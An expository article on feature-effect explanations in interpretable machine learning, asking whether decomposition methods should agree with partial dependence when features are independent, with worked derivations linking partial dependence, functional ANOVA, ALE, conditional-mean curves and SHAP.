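# Consistency with partial dependence: should explanations of feature effects agree when features are independent?

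## Feature effects, partial dependence and independent features

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to explain the output of models that are too complicated to read directly. Much of it concerns feature effects, which describe how a model's prediction changes with one input or several together. Researchers have proposed many ways of computing them, and two methods can give different answers for the same model. One proposed rule is that, at least when the inputs are statistically independent, all methods should agree with an average called partial dependence.

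A model might predict how many bicycles people will rent from a city's hire scheme on a given day, using the temperature, humidity, wind speed and season. These inputs are the model's features, and the function f that maps them to the output is its prediction function. If the model is a random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees, nobody can understand f by inspecting the trees, but anyone can enter a day's feature values and see the prediction. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, call a model a black box when the behaviour of its prediction function is hard to understand, and a method model-agnostic when it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

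A natural question about such a model is how a feature affects the prediction. For temperature, the answer usually depends on the other features. Ten extra degrees might add a thousand rentals on a dry day and two hundred on a humid one. To draw one curve for temperature, we have to decide how to handle humidity, wind and season.

### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001) dealt with the other features by averaging over them, in *Greedy function approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting (a way of building a predictor out of many small trees). To find the curve's height at 25 degrees, for example, the method replaces each recorded day's temperature with 25, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this at other temperatures and joining the points gives the full curve.

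Molnar works through this case in a textbook chapter, *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*. For a random forest fitted to daily bike rentals, the temperature curve rises up to about 20 degrees, flattens, and drops slightly around 30. Categorical features work the same way. The value for summer is the average prediction after every day's season is changed to "summer". The curves describe the model's predictions, which may not reflect how people actually rent bikes. For example, predicted rentals do not fall as the wind rises from 25 to 35 km/h, probably because the training data include so few days that windy.

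For the general definition, let J be any set of features, x_J the values at which to fix them, and X_rest the remaining features, with a capital letter because they vary at random. The partial dependence (PD) of f on J is

PD_J(x_J) = E[f(x_J, X_rest)],

where the expectation E runs over the joint distribution that the remaining features have on their own, whatever the value of x_J. If J contains every feature, there is nothing left to average over and PD is f itself. If J is empty, PD is a single number, the mean prediction.

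With a table of n rows, the estimate of PD_J(x_J) is the plain average

(1/n) · [f(x_J, rest of row 1) + … + f(x_J, rest of row n)].

Suppose f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 and the data have three rows, with x2 equal to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. To estimate the partial dependence of the first feature at 0.6, we set x1 to 0.6 in each row, which gives predictions of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.54, and average them to get 0.32. The estimate does not use the observed values of x1.

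*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of such an estimate into components. If the rows were not used to train the model, the estimate is unbiased for the model's own PD, and its variance is the variance of the individual predictions divided by the number of rows, n. For x1·x2 at x1 = 0.6, with x2 uniform between 0 and 1, that gives a typical error of 0.1 from three rows and 0.01 from three hundred. Practitioners disagree about whether to use training rows or held-out ones. In the paper's simulations, the bias from using training rows was negligible, and their larger number usually mattered more.

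The product x1·x2 is the simplest function in which two features interact, and it is easy to handle exactly. Let both features be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that each has mean 1/2. Because they are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, and the mean prediction is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. For the first feature's curve, hold x1 fixed and average over the second:

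PD_1(x1) = E[x1·X2] = x1 · E[X2] = x1/2.

The PD curve for x1 is a straight line that rises from 0 to 1/2. By symmetry, PD_2(x2) = x2/2, and the PD of both features together is x1·x2.

That line doesn't show how the effect of x1 depends on x2. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.9 when x2 is 0.9, but by only 0.1 when x2 is 0.1. The line's slope of 1/2 is the average of all these slopes. Friedman identified that PD completely describes how f varies with the chosen features when f is either the sum or the product of a function of those features and a function of the others. The product x1·x2 is an example of the second case, and x1/2 has the right shape. But the second case also requires the other factor to have a non-zero average. If x2 were uniform from −1 to 1, PD_1 would be zero everywhere, although x1 would change the prediction in almost every individual case. A fuller account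 of f has to describe separately what the features do alone and what they do jointly.

### Splitting a prediction function into terms

A functional decomposition is a way of writing f as a constant plus one term for each non-empty subset of the features. With two features this is

f(x1, x2) = f_0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2).

The terms f_1 and f_2, each a function of one feature, are the main effects, and f_12 is an interaction term. With d features there are 2^d terms counting the constant, so ten features give 1,024, though many may be zero. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, treat a decomposition method as a procedure that takes any f and returns the full set of terms.

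PD supplies one such recipe. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, state that when features are independent, the term for a set of features is the prediction averaged over all features outside the set, minus the terms for all its smaller subsets. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give an example in which the mean prediction is 5 and, at one input, the first feature's PD is 10, the second's is 3, and the pair's is 12. The main effects are then 10 − 5 = 5 and 3 − 5 = −2. Without an interaction, the pair's PD would be 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. It is 12, so the interaction term is 4.

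For the product, the recipe gives a constant of 1/4 and main effects x1/2 − 1/4 and x2/2 − 1/4. The remainder is the interaction, (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2). Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, find that a product of n independent features with a common mean μ has the constant μ^n and main effects μ^(n−1)·x_i − μ^n. Setting n = 2 and μ = 1/2 gives 1/4 and x_i/2 − 1/4, which match the constant and main effects above.

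Nothing in the definition of a decomposition forces this choice, however. Take any function of x1, add it to the main effect of x1 and subtract it from the interaction term. The sum is unchanged, and every term is still a function of the features it is allowed to depend on. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show the problem with an identity that, for the plain product, reads

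x1·x2 = −αβ + β·x1 + α·x2 + (x1 − α)(x2 − β).

It holds for every pair of numbers α and β. Here are four of the splits it produces, with α and β equal.

| α = β | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1·x2 |
| 1/2 | −1/4 | x1/2 | x2/2 | (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) |
| 1 | −1 | x1 | x2 | (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) |
| −1 | −1 | −x1 | −x2 | (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) |

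All four rows add up to x1·x2 at every point. An analyst who looked only at the x1 column would conclude from the first row that x1 has no effect by itself, from the second that it raises the prediction by half a unit per unit, from the third that it raises it by one unit per unit, and from the fourth that it lowers it. The last conclusion is absurd because the function never falls as x1 rises, but the requirement that the effects add up to the function does not rule it out.

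Shifting each term so that it averages zero determines only the constants (the second row becomes the split from the PD recipe), but leaves the slopes β and α as free as before.

The same problem arises when each term is just a small table of numbers, as Lengerich and colleagues show with two yes/no features coded 0 and 1. The logical operations AND and OR, which look like two different kinds of interaction, each equal a constant, plus the same two main effects, plus a multiple of a single pattern that is +1 where the features differ and −1 where they match. The multiple is −1/4 for AND and +1/4 for OR. Lengerich and colleagues give four sets of tables that produce identical outputs but invite contradictory readings. In models they trained on real datasets, reading the fitted terms directly could also support conclusions that disappeared once they put the terms into a standard form.

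So a feature's main effect is defined only once we choose a decomposition. Hiabu and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, say this choice needs an identification constraint, an extra condition that picks one of the infinitely many decompositions. The constraint cannot come from f, because every decomposition reproduces f exactly. It has to come from a view about what the terms are for, which is why researchers propose requirements for decompositions and argue about them.

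### Independent features

The calculation for x1·x2 assumed that the features are mutually independent, which means that their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. The probability of any combination of values is then the product of the probabilities of the individual values, and knowing any number of the features gives no information about the rest.

Two weaker conditions are often used in place of mutual independence: pairwise independence, in which any two features are independent of each other, and zero correlation, which only rules out a linear trend between two features. A standard example with three features satisfies both conditions but not mutual independence. Let X1 and X2 record the results of two fair coin tosses as 0 or 1, and let X3 be 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three features are independent, so all the correlations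 are zero, yet any two determine the third. Only four of the eight conceivable combinations occur, each with probability 1/4, whereas mutual independence would give all eight a probability of 1/8.

This matters for PD even when the curve concerns a single feature. Consider a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of the three features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. In the coin example the number of ones is always zero or two, so the model outputs 0 for every possible case. To compute PD_1, we fix X1 and draw X2 and X3 from their own joint distribution, which makes all four of their combinations equally likely. Half of the resulting triples are impossible, and the model outputs 1 on exactly those, so PD_1 is 1/2 at both values of X1. Checking the pairwise correlations would not have revealed the problem, because they are all zero. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the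 Predictors They Induce*, point out that pairwise correlations miss non-linear dependence, and that testing directly for dependence among features is hard in more than a few dimensions.

This cannot happen when the features are mutually independent. PD creates unobserved inputs by combining a fixed value of one feature with the other features' values from a row of the data. If the features are independent, every combination of plausible values is plausible, since its probability is a product of numbers above zero. Shuffling one column in a large table of independent features also leaves the table's statistical make-up unchanged, so the rows PD creates are as typical as the rows in the data. In the running example, every point of the unit square is equally likely, and computing PD_1 at x1 = 0.6 means averaging f along a line inside the square. The assumption fails for the bicycle data, where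 the averaging includes winter days reset to 30 degrees.

Independence makes the averaging harmless only in this sense. An average can still hide an interaction between independent features, as the flat curve for x2 between −1 and 1 showed.

Iwasawa and Matsumori propose six requirements for a decomposition method. The sixth is that its terms must agree with PD whenever the features are mutually independent, though they call the need for such a strong condition "debatable". Is failing to match PD in the independent case enough reason to reject a decomposition? If it is, how much can we conclude from that about the dependent features that most real data contain?

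## What the consistency requirement says

Iwasawa and Matsumori started from accumulated local effects (ALE), a feature-effect curve that averages the local slope of f over data near each feature value and adds up the averages. Apley and Zhu, who introduced ALE, had shown that it extends to a full functional decomposition, and they presented that decomposition's good properties as if they were special to ALE. Iwasawa and Matsumori argue that any decomposition needs such properties to capture interactions accurately. They turned the properties into formal requirements and added some of their own, including the sixth, consistency with PD. They called any method that meets all six an interaction decomposition.

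### Operators that extract terms

A decomposition method has an operator H_J for each set of features J. The operator takes a function of all the features and returns a function of the features in J. Applying H_J to the prediction function f gives the term for J, f_J = H_J(f). For the empty set, the term H_∅(f) is the constant f_0.

The operators have to be linear. If one model's output is the average of two other models', each of its terms must be the average of their corresponding terms. The operators also have to work on any function, not only on f, so that they can be applied to a term from an earlier decomposition. To ensure that all the averages exist, Iwasawa and Matsumori assume that the features vary over a bounded range and that the functions are bounded.

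The symbol H_J does not show that the result can depend on how the features are distributed. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) make this dependence explicit by writing a decomposition as an operator that takes the function, the feature distribution and the feature set as inputs. This matters for P6, which applies only to some distributions.

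One more idea is needed before the list. Iwasawa and Matsumori write ∂g/∂x_J = 0 when a function g has nothing that involves all the features in J together. For smooth functions this is the usual mixed partial derivative. To cover categorical features they use differences instead, and for the pair {1, 2} the condition becomes

g(x1, x2) − g(a1, x2) − g(x1, a2) + g(a1, a2) = 0 for all values x1, x2, a1 and a2.

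The sum x1 + x2 passes this test, but the product x1·x2 fails it because the left-hand side works out to (x1 − a1)(x2 − a2). In general, the condition holds exactly when g is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in J. Such a g has no joint part in J. If J is a single feature, this means g ignores that feature.

### The six requirements

In the table, E stands for the average over all features, and the sign ∘ means "apply the right-hand operator first".

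| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1, unbiasedness | H_∅ = E, and E ∘ H_J = 0 for non-empty J | The constant is the mean prediction, and every other term averages zero |
| P2, relevance | If ∂g/∂x_J = 0, then H_J(g) = 0 | A function with no joint part in J has no term for J |
| P3, lean decomposability | If g depends only on x_J, then Σ H_J'(g) = g, summing over all J' ⊆ J | A function of the features in J is the sum of the terms for J and its subsets |
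| P4, idempotence | H_J ∘ H_J = H_J | Extracting the term for J a second time leaves it unchanged |
| P5, operational orthogonality | H_J' ∘ H_J = 0 for J' ≠ J | The term for J contains no term for any other set |
| P6, consistency with PD | For independent features, Σ H_J'(g) = E[g(x_J, X_rest)], summing over all J' ⊆ J | The terms for J and its subsets add up to the partial dependence on J |

The earlier split of x1·x2 with the constant −1/4 breaks P1 because its main effects, x1/2 and x2/2, average 1/4 instead of zero. When every term averages zero, a term's sign shows whether a feature value pushes the prediction above or below the average prediction. Iwasawa and Matsumori concede that one could do without P1. But shifting the terms of a method that meets the other five requirements can always make it meet P1 too, so P1 only removes an arbitrary choice.

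P2 fails if a method assigns an effect to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose the model is f = x2, and X2 equals X1 plus independent noise with mean zero. Among cases with a given value x1, the average prediction is x1. A method that took this average as the effect of x1 would give x1 a main effect, even though x1 does not appear in the model.

A method that reported only main effects and left out interactions would violate P3. For x1·x2, its terms would add up to x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4 instead of x1·x2. P3 is also stronger than the condition that all the terms add up to f, which leaves the smaller terms arbitrary. Under P3, a function of two features in a ten-feature model must equal the sum of just four terms: the constant, the two main effects and the interaction between the two features.

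P4 and P5 express the idea that a term should be indivisible. A method that halved every main effect would violate P4 because it would extract x1/2 − 1/4 from x1 − 1/2, and then x1/4 − 1/8 from x1/2 − 1/4.

The PD recipe can break both P4 and P5 when the features are dependent. Iwasawa and Matsumori take f = x1·x2·x3, with X1 = U, X2 = U + V and X3 = W, where U, V and W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of X1·X2 is 1, so the PD of x3 is x3 itself. The PD of the pair {1, 3} is x1·x3 times the mean of X2, which is zero. Subtracting the lower-order terms leaves −x3 as the "interaction" between x1 and x3, although x1 does not appear in it. Extracting the {1, 3} term from −x3 gives 0, but P4 requires −x3. Extracting the main effect of x3 gives −x3, but P5 requires 0.

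Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, a common measure of interaction strength, implicitly relies on this recipe. The squared statistic divides the mean square of the interaction term by the mean square of the sum of that term and the two main effects. For the pair {1, 3} in this example, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.

P4 is redundant because it follows from P3 and P5. By P3, the term for J is the sum of the terms extracted from it for J and its subsets, and by P5, all of these are zero except the one for J. The second half of P1 is also redundant because it follows from P5.

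P6 adds no constraint for additive models (those without interactions), because the first three requirements already determine their main effects. Suppose f = g1(x1) + g2(x2). By linearity, the main effect of x1 is the one extracted from g1 plus the one extracted from g2, which is zero by P2. By P3, the constant and the main effect extracted from g1 add up to g1, and by P1 the constant is its mean. So the main effect of x1 is g1(x1) minus its mean, whatever the dependence between the features. This property is called additive recovery.

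P6 adds a requirement beyond P1 to P5 as soon as there is an interaction. One method for polynomials assigns each product of powers to the features that appear in it, then centres the terms. For x1·x2, it gives the constant 1/4, no main effects and the interaction term x1·x2 − 1/4. Iwasawa and Matsumori observe that this method meets P1 to P5. But in the running example, the constant and the main effect of x1 add up to 1/4, whereas P6 requires x1/2.

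### From the requirement to functional ANOVA

P6 does not say that each term equals a partial dependence. It says that a running total does. The pair's PD, for instance, contains the constant, both main effects and the interaction. In the running example there is one equation for each set of features:

- f_0 = 1/4
- f_0 + f_1(x1) = x1/2
- f_0 + f_2(x2) = x2/2
- f_0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2) = x1·x2

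Solving these equations in order, starting with the first, repeats the PD recipe and gives the same terms: 1/4, x1/2 − 1/4, x2/2 − 1/4 and (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2).

With two features, P1 already gives the first equation and P3 gives the last, so P6 adds only the two in the middle. With ten features, P6 adds 1,022 of the 1,024.

The same procedure works for any number of features, since each new equation contains only one unknown term. For three features it gives

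f_123 = PD_123 − PD_12 − PD_13 − PD_23 + PD_1 + PD_2 + PD_3 − PD_∅,

where PD_∅ is the mean prediction. The general formula is

f_J = Σ (−1)^(|J| − |J'|) · PD_J', summing over all subsets J' of J,

where |J| is the number of features in J. The sign is plus if J' lacks an even number of J's features and minus if it lacks an odd number.

This is the inclusion-exclusion principle. We can check it by replacing each PD on the right with the sum of terms that P6 equates it to, and counting how often each term f_K appears. It appears once for every set J' that contains K and lies inside J. If K is smaller than J, half of those sets have a plus sign and half have a minus sign, so f_K cancels. If K is J, the only such set is J itself, so f_J remains with a plus sign. *Learning multivariate functions with low-dimensional structures using polynomial bases* (2019) gives both the step-by-step definition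 and this direct formula for the terms of functional ANOVA.

Functional ANOVA, which goes back to Hoeffding in 1948, decomposes f for independent features into uncorrelated terms whose variances sum to the variance of f. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical formula, in which each term is the same alternating sum with the average prediction given x_J' in place of PD_J'. When the features are independent, these two averages are equal because knowing x_J' does not change the distribution of the other features. P6 therefore amounts to requiring that a method return functional ANOVA whenever the features are independent.

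We can also derive directly from the alternating sum that the terms are uncorrelated. For any feature j in J, the subsets of J form pairs that differ only in whether they contain j. The PDs of the two sets in a pair enter the sum with opposite signs, and averaging the larger set's PD over X_j gives the smaller set's PD. Every pair therefore cancels when averaged over X_j, so f_J averages to zero over each of its features with the others held fixed. According to *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017), functional ANOVA is the only decomposition with this property. For any two different terms, at least one feature belongs to only one of them, and averaging their product over that feature first gives zero.

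In the running example, each main effect has variance 1/48 and the interaction has variance 1/144. The three variances add up to 7/144, the variance of x1·x2, so the main effects account for six sevenths of it.

When features are independent, P6 allows only one decomposition, so any two interaction decompositions must agree. The other five requirements are then redundant, because the decomposition P6 allows, functional ANOVA, already meets them. They matter when features are dependent, where P6 imposes no condition.

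The acceptable answer depends on the distribution. If the two features are independent with means m1 and m2, P6 gives x1·x2 the main effect m2·(x1 − m1) for the first feature. Stretching the range of x2 to 0 through 2 doubles its mean and therefore the slope reported for x1, even though the model is unchanged. In the family of splits with free numbers α and β, P6 sets α and β equal to the feature means. Quintero and colleagues give a simpler case with f = x1 + x2. When both features have mean zero, the main effect of x1 is x1. If the first feature instead has mean μ, its main effect is x1 − μ and the constant changes from 0 to μ.

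### Building a decomposition from rough operators

Checking six requirements on 2^d operators would be tedious. Iwasawa and Matsumori prove a theorem that replaces most of this work with three simpler checks.

1. For each non-empty set J, choose a linear operator L_J that turns any function into a function of the features in J. It can be a rough attempt at capturing what those features do.
2. Let H_∅ be the mean.
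3. Going from single features to larger sets, apply L_J to get a rough function r. Decompose r with the operators already built for the smaller sets, and subtract all the resulting terms from r. What remains is the term for J.

In symbols, the third step is H_J = (I − Σ H_J') ∘ L_J, where I leaves a function unchanged and the sum runs over every proper subset J' of J, including the empty set.

The third step needs to subtract the lower-order terms of r rather than those of f. Suppose a rough operator for the pair turned the product x1·x2 into r = x1·x2 + 3·x1, with an error of 3·x1. With single-feature operators based on PD, the lower-order terms of r are a constant of 7/4 and main effects of 3.5·x1 − 7/4 for the first feature and x2/2 − 1/4 for the second. Subtracting them from r removes the error and leaves (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2). Subtracting the lower-order terms of f instead would leave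 3·x1 inside the interaction term.

The rough operators therefore only have to get the joint part right. The theorem's three conditions make this precise:

- P2*: if g has no joint part in J, then neither does L_J(g).
- P3*: if g depends only on the features in J, then L_J(g) − g has no joint part in J.
- P6*: if the features are independent, then L_J(g) minus the partial dependence of g on J has no joint part in J, for any g.

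If the rough operators meet P2* and P3*, the finished method meets P1 to P5. If they also meet P6*, it meets P6.

The proof is by induction on the number of features in J. For a single feature, a function with no joint part is a constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. For a larger J, a function with no joint part in J is a sum of functions of smaller sets of features. If P2 and P3 already hold for those sets, the lower-order terms add up to the function, so the subtraction in step 3 leaves zero.

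P2 holds because if g has no joint part in J, then by P2* neither does L_J(g), so the term for J is zero. For P3, let g depend only on the features in J. By P3*, L_J(g) is g plus an error with no joint part, and the subtraction removes the error. This leaves g minus its own lower-order terms, and adding those terms back gives g. P5 holds because the term for J is a function with its lower-order terms already removed, so there are none left to extract. P4 then follows as before.

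To show that P6 holds, assume the features are independent. By P6*, replacing L_J(g) with the partial dependence of g on J changes only parts that the subtraction removes. The term for J is therefore that partial dependence minus its lower-order terms. The lower-order terms of the partial dependence are the same as those of g, because averaging features out in two stages gives the same result as averaging them out at once. Adding them back gives the partial dependence on J, as P6 requires.

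The three conditions are also necessary, since the finished operators meet P2, P3 or P6 only if the rough ones meet the starred version of that property. This construction can produce every interaction decomposition, because an analyst can use the decomposition's finished operators as the rough ones.

PD is the simplest choice for L_J, and it passes all three tests even when the features are dependent. In the three-feature example, the rough function for the pair {1, 3} and its lower-order terms are all zero, so the interaction term is now 0 instead of −x3. The main effect of x3 is still x3, and the term for all three features is x1·x2·x3 − x3. Iwasawa and Matsumori call this the proper PD-based decomposition and the older recipe the naive one. The two give identical terms when features are independent, so the naive recipe satisfies P6. It still fails P4 and P5 when features are dependent,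 so agreeing with PD in the independent case doesn't guarantee that a method behaves well outside it.

In earlier related work in mathematics, *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) gave formulas for splitting a function of d variables into 2^d terms. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) describes the construction, which uses one operation per variable. Each operation removes its variable from a function, leaves functions without that variable unchanged, and can be combined with the others in any order. Averaging over the variable gives functional ANOVA, while fixing it at a reference value gives the anchored decomposition, the kind of method that P6 is meant to exclude. Iwasawa and Matsumori's rough operators need not be built one variable at a time, so they allow for methods such as ALE, which Iwasawa and Matsumori show to be an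 interaction decomposition.

Iwasawa and Matsumori treat P6 somewhat separately from the other requirements in both the February 2024 version of their paper and the April revision. The theorem also separates it, so anyone who rejects P6 can drop P6* and keep everything else.

### How far the requirement reaches

Iwasawa and Matsumori state P6 for linear operators that return a term for every set of features. Many explanation methods return something else, such as a curve for one feature or a score for one prediction. Iwasawa and Matsumori do not extend P6 to these methods.

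P6 also concerns exact averages, not estimates. Iwasawa and Matsumori note that functional ANOVA and PD can give different results on real data even when they coincide in theory, because the usual estimation methods differ. So a small mismatch between two plots is not evidence that either method violates P6.

A method can produce a decomposition and still fall outside the definition. Asashiba and colleagues describe one called maximum interpretation decomposition. The user chooses a maximum order m, usually one or two. The method then finds the terms with up to m features whose sum is closest to f. It sets all other terms to zero except the term for all d features, which takes the remainder. Suppose there are three independent features, m is 1 and f is x1·x2. The main effects agree with functional ANOVA, but the interaction between x1 and x2 ends up in the term for all three features, although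 f does not depend on x3. This violates P2 and P3, and it violates P6 for the pair {1, 2}. P6 still holds for every single feature, which may be enough for someone who only wants to read the main effects.

For a method that returns one curve per feature, the natural version of P6 requires each curve to match that feature's PD curve up to a constant when the features are independent. Selbæk and Hammer show that the centred PD curves are then exactly the one-feature terms of functional ANOVA. This version keeps only P6's equations for single features. With two features this loses nothing, because the interaction is f minus the constant and the main effects. With three features, the curves determine only the sum of the four interaction terms.

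Individual conditional expectation plots are harder to judge by this requirement. They draw a curve for each row of the data, showing how that row's prediction changes with one feature. For x1·x2 plotted against x1, each row's curve is a line whose slope is that row's value of x2. The curves average to PD by construction, but requiring each one to match PD would defeat the plot's purpose of showing how much they differ.

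The most widely used scores for explaining a single prediction come from SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP starts from the mean prediction and reveals the features one at a time, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's score is its average contribution over all possible orders. When only some features are known, the expected prediction is usually defined as either the average prediction among cases that share the known values or the PD at those values. The two definitions are equivalent when the features are independent.

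In the running example, the prediction at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9 is 0.54. The expected prediction is 0.25 with nothing known, 0.30 with only x1 known and 0.45 with only x2 known. Revealing x1 first adds 0.05 and revealing it second adds 0.09, so its score is the average, 0.07. The score of x2 is the average of 0.20 and 0.24, which is 0.22. The two scores add up to 0.29, the amount by which the prediction exceeds its mean.

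The main effect of x1 at this point is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the SHAP score does not match the centred PD even though the features are independent. The difference comes from the interaction term, which is 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04. As Ferrere and colleagues explain, when features are independent, SHAP divides each functional ANOVA term equally among the features in it, so x1 and x2 each get 0.02.

If P6 required a feature's score to equal its centred PD, SHAP would fail. But the scores would then be 0.05 and 0.20, which do not add up to the 0.29 that SHAP is supposed to distribute. A weaker version would require only that, for independent features, the scores be computed from partial dependences. SHAP meets that version, as does any other rule for dividing the interaction, including one that gives all 0.04 to x1. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*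 (2026) notes that PD and the PD-based version of SHAP both rest on a decomposition that reduces to functional ANOVA when the features are independent.

A third version applies to averages of scores. Asashiba and colleagues describe how to turn SHAP scores into a feature-effect curve by averaging a feature's scores over all cases with the same value of that feature. In the running example, the interaction term averages zero over x2 at every value of x1, so the averaged score at x1 = 0.6 is exactly the main effect, 0.05. Under this version, SHAP would agree with PD about the model's overall behaviour, but its score for an individual case could still differ.

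## Why different effect curves coincide when features are independent

PD averages predictions over the marginal distribution of the remaining features. Several other methods average over the conditional distribution of those features given X1 = x1. If X1 is independent of the remaining features, these two distributions are the same, which explains most of the agreements in this section. The methods differ mainly in whether they average the prediction, its slope or a series of differences between predictions.

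Below, x1 is the feature of interest and X_rest is all the other features. The running example is f = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The partial dependence (PD) of x1 is then x1/2, and subtracting its average gives the centred version, x1/2 − 1/4.

### The conditional-mean curve

The conditional-mean curve is the average prediction among cases that have a given value of the feature:

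M_1(x1) = E[f(X1, X_rest) | X1 = x1].

To estimate it, an analyst averages the predictions for the rows whose x1 is close to the chosen value, without altering any row. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls the result a marginal plot, or M plot. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, use the same name but point out that the name is counter-intuitive, because the average is taken over a conditional distribution.

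Let p(x_rest | x1) be the density of the remaining features given x1, and p(x_rest) their density when x1 is unknown. Then

M_1(x1) = ∫ f(x1, x_rest) · p(x_rest | x1) dx_rest
= ∫ f(x1, x_rest) · p(x_rest) dx_rest
= PD_1(x1).

The first line is the definition. The second follows from independence, since knowing x1 does not change the density of the other features. The third is the definition of PD. The two curves are therefore equal without any centring. In the running example, x2 averages 1/2 both among cases with x1 = 0.6 and among all cases, so both curves have height 0.3 at x1 = 0.6.

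In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) calculate effects from both conditional means and partial dependence (PD) for the function β1·x1 + β2·x2 + β12·x1·x2 with two normally distributed features. The main effect of x1 computed from conditional means contains several terms that the PD version lacks, each with the covariance of the two features as a factor. Jointly normal features are independent when their covariance is zero, and all the extra terms then disappear.

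Both methods estimate the same number, but their estimates can still differ. With three hundred rows, the PD estimate at x1 = 0.6 has a typical error of 0.01. A conditional-mean estimate that uses the thirty rows nearest to 0.6 has a typical error of about 0.03, since it averages a tenth as many predictions. A gap of a few hundredths between the two plots would not be unusual.

### Accumulated local effects

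ALE averages slopes instead of predictions. At each value z of the feature, it takes the slope of f in the x1 direction and averages it over cases with X1 = z. It then adds up these average slopes from the feature's lowest value, a, to x1:

A_1(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1(X1, X_rest) | X1 = z] dz, for z from a to x1.

The last step subtracts the mean of A_1, so that the curve averages zero. If X1 is independent of the rest, the average slope at z is

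E[∂f/∂x1(z, X_rest) | X1 = z]
= E[∂f/∂x1(z, X_rest)]
= d/dz E[f(z, X_rest)]
= PD_1′(z).

The first equality uses independence. The second holds because the average of many slopes is the slope of the average, provided f is smooth enough to exchange the two operations. Adding up the slope of PD from a to x1 gives

A_1(x1) = PD_1(x1) − PD_1(a).

The two curves differ only by the constant PD_1(a), which disappears when both are centred. In the running example, the slope of f in the x1 direction is x2, which averages 1/2 at every value of x1. Accumulating this average gives x1/2, and centring gives x1/2 − 1/4.

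This derivation does not cover tree-based models, whose predictions move in jumps, with a slope of zero everywhere else. The usual estimate of ALE, however, uses differences between predictions instead of derivatives. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe the steps:

1. Cut the range of the feature into intervals that contain about equally many rows.
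2. For each row, make two predictions, one with x1 set to the upper edge of its interval and one with x1 set to the lower edge. Leave the other features as they are and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains x1, and centre the resulting curve.

This procedure also reduces to PD, without using slopes. If X1 is independent of the other features, the rows in an interval are a random sample of those features' values. The expected difference for an interval is then the PD at its upper edge minus the PD at its lower edge. When we add these differences up to a given edge, the PD values at the intermediate edges cancel, leaving the PD at that edge minus the PD at the first. The expected curve therefore matches PD up to a constant at every edge.

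With three hundred rows and ten equal intervals, the uncentred ALE estimate for x1·x2 at x1 = 0.6 has a typical error of 0.013, slightly more than the 0.01 for PD. ALE needs 600 predictions for the whole curve, while PD needs 3,300 to cover the same eleven interval edges.

For a pair of features, ALE averages the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope in x1 changes with x2, and accumulates it in both directions. It then subtracts the resulting function's main effects and mean. For x1·x2, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, which accumulates to x1·x2. Subtracting the main effects x1/2 − 1/4 and x2/2 − 1/4 and the mean 1/4 leaves (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2), the interaction term of functional ANOVA. Whenever the features are independent, accumulation gives the pair's PD plus functions of a single feature, which the subtraction removes. Iwasawa and Matsumori make this argument for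 any set of features to prove that ALE satisfies P6.

They use the same idea to construct a new method. It takes a representative value r for x1, such as the median. For each case with X1 = x1, it subtracts the prediction with x1 reset to r from the actual prediction, then averages the differences. When the features are independent, this average is PD_1(x1) − PD_1(r), which is again PD up to a constant.

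When the curves agree, scores computed from them also agree. Zhu and Apley measure the importance of a feature's main effect by the variance of its ALE curve. Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how a simulation's output depends on its inputs, use the variance of the conditional-mean curve. Under independence, both variances equal that of the PD curve, which is 1/48 in the running example.

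### Shapley values

As explained earlier, the Shapley value of x1 for one prediction is the average of

v(S together with x1) − v(S)

over all possible orders of revealing the features. Here S contains the features revealed before x1, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those are known. The marginal version sets v(S) to PD_S(x_S), and the conditional version sets it to E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

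The argument for the conditional-mean curve applies to any set of features that is independent of the features outside it. If the features are mutually independent, it applies to every set, so the two versions use the same v and give the same Shapley values. Zhu and Apley note that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, considered the conditional version but computed the marginal one as an approximation. The approximation is exact when the features are independent.

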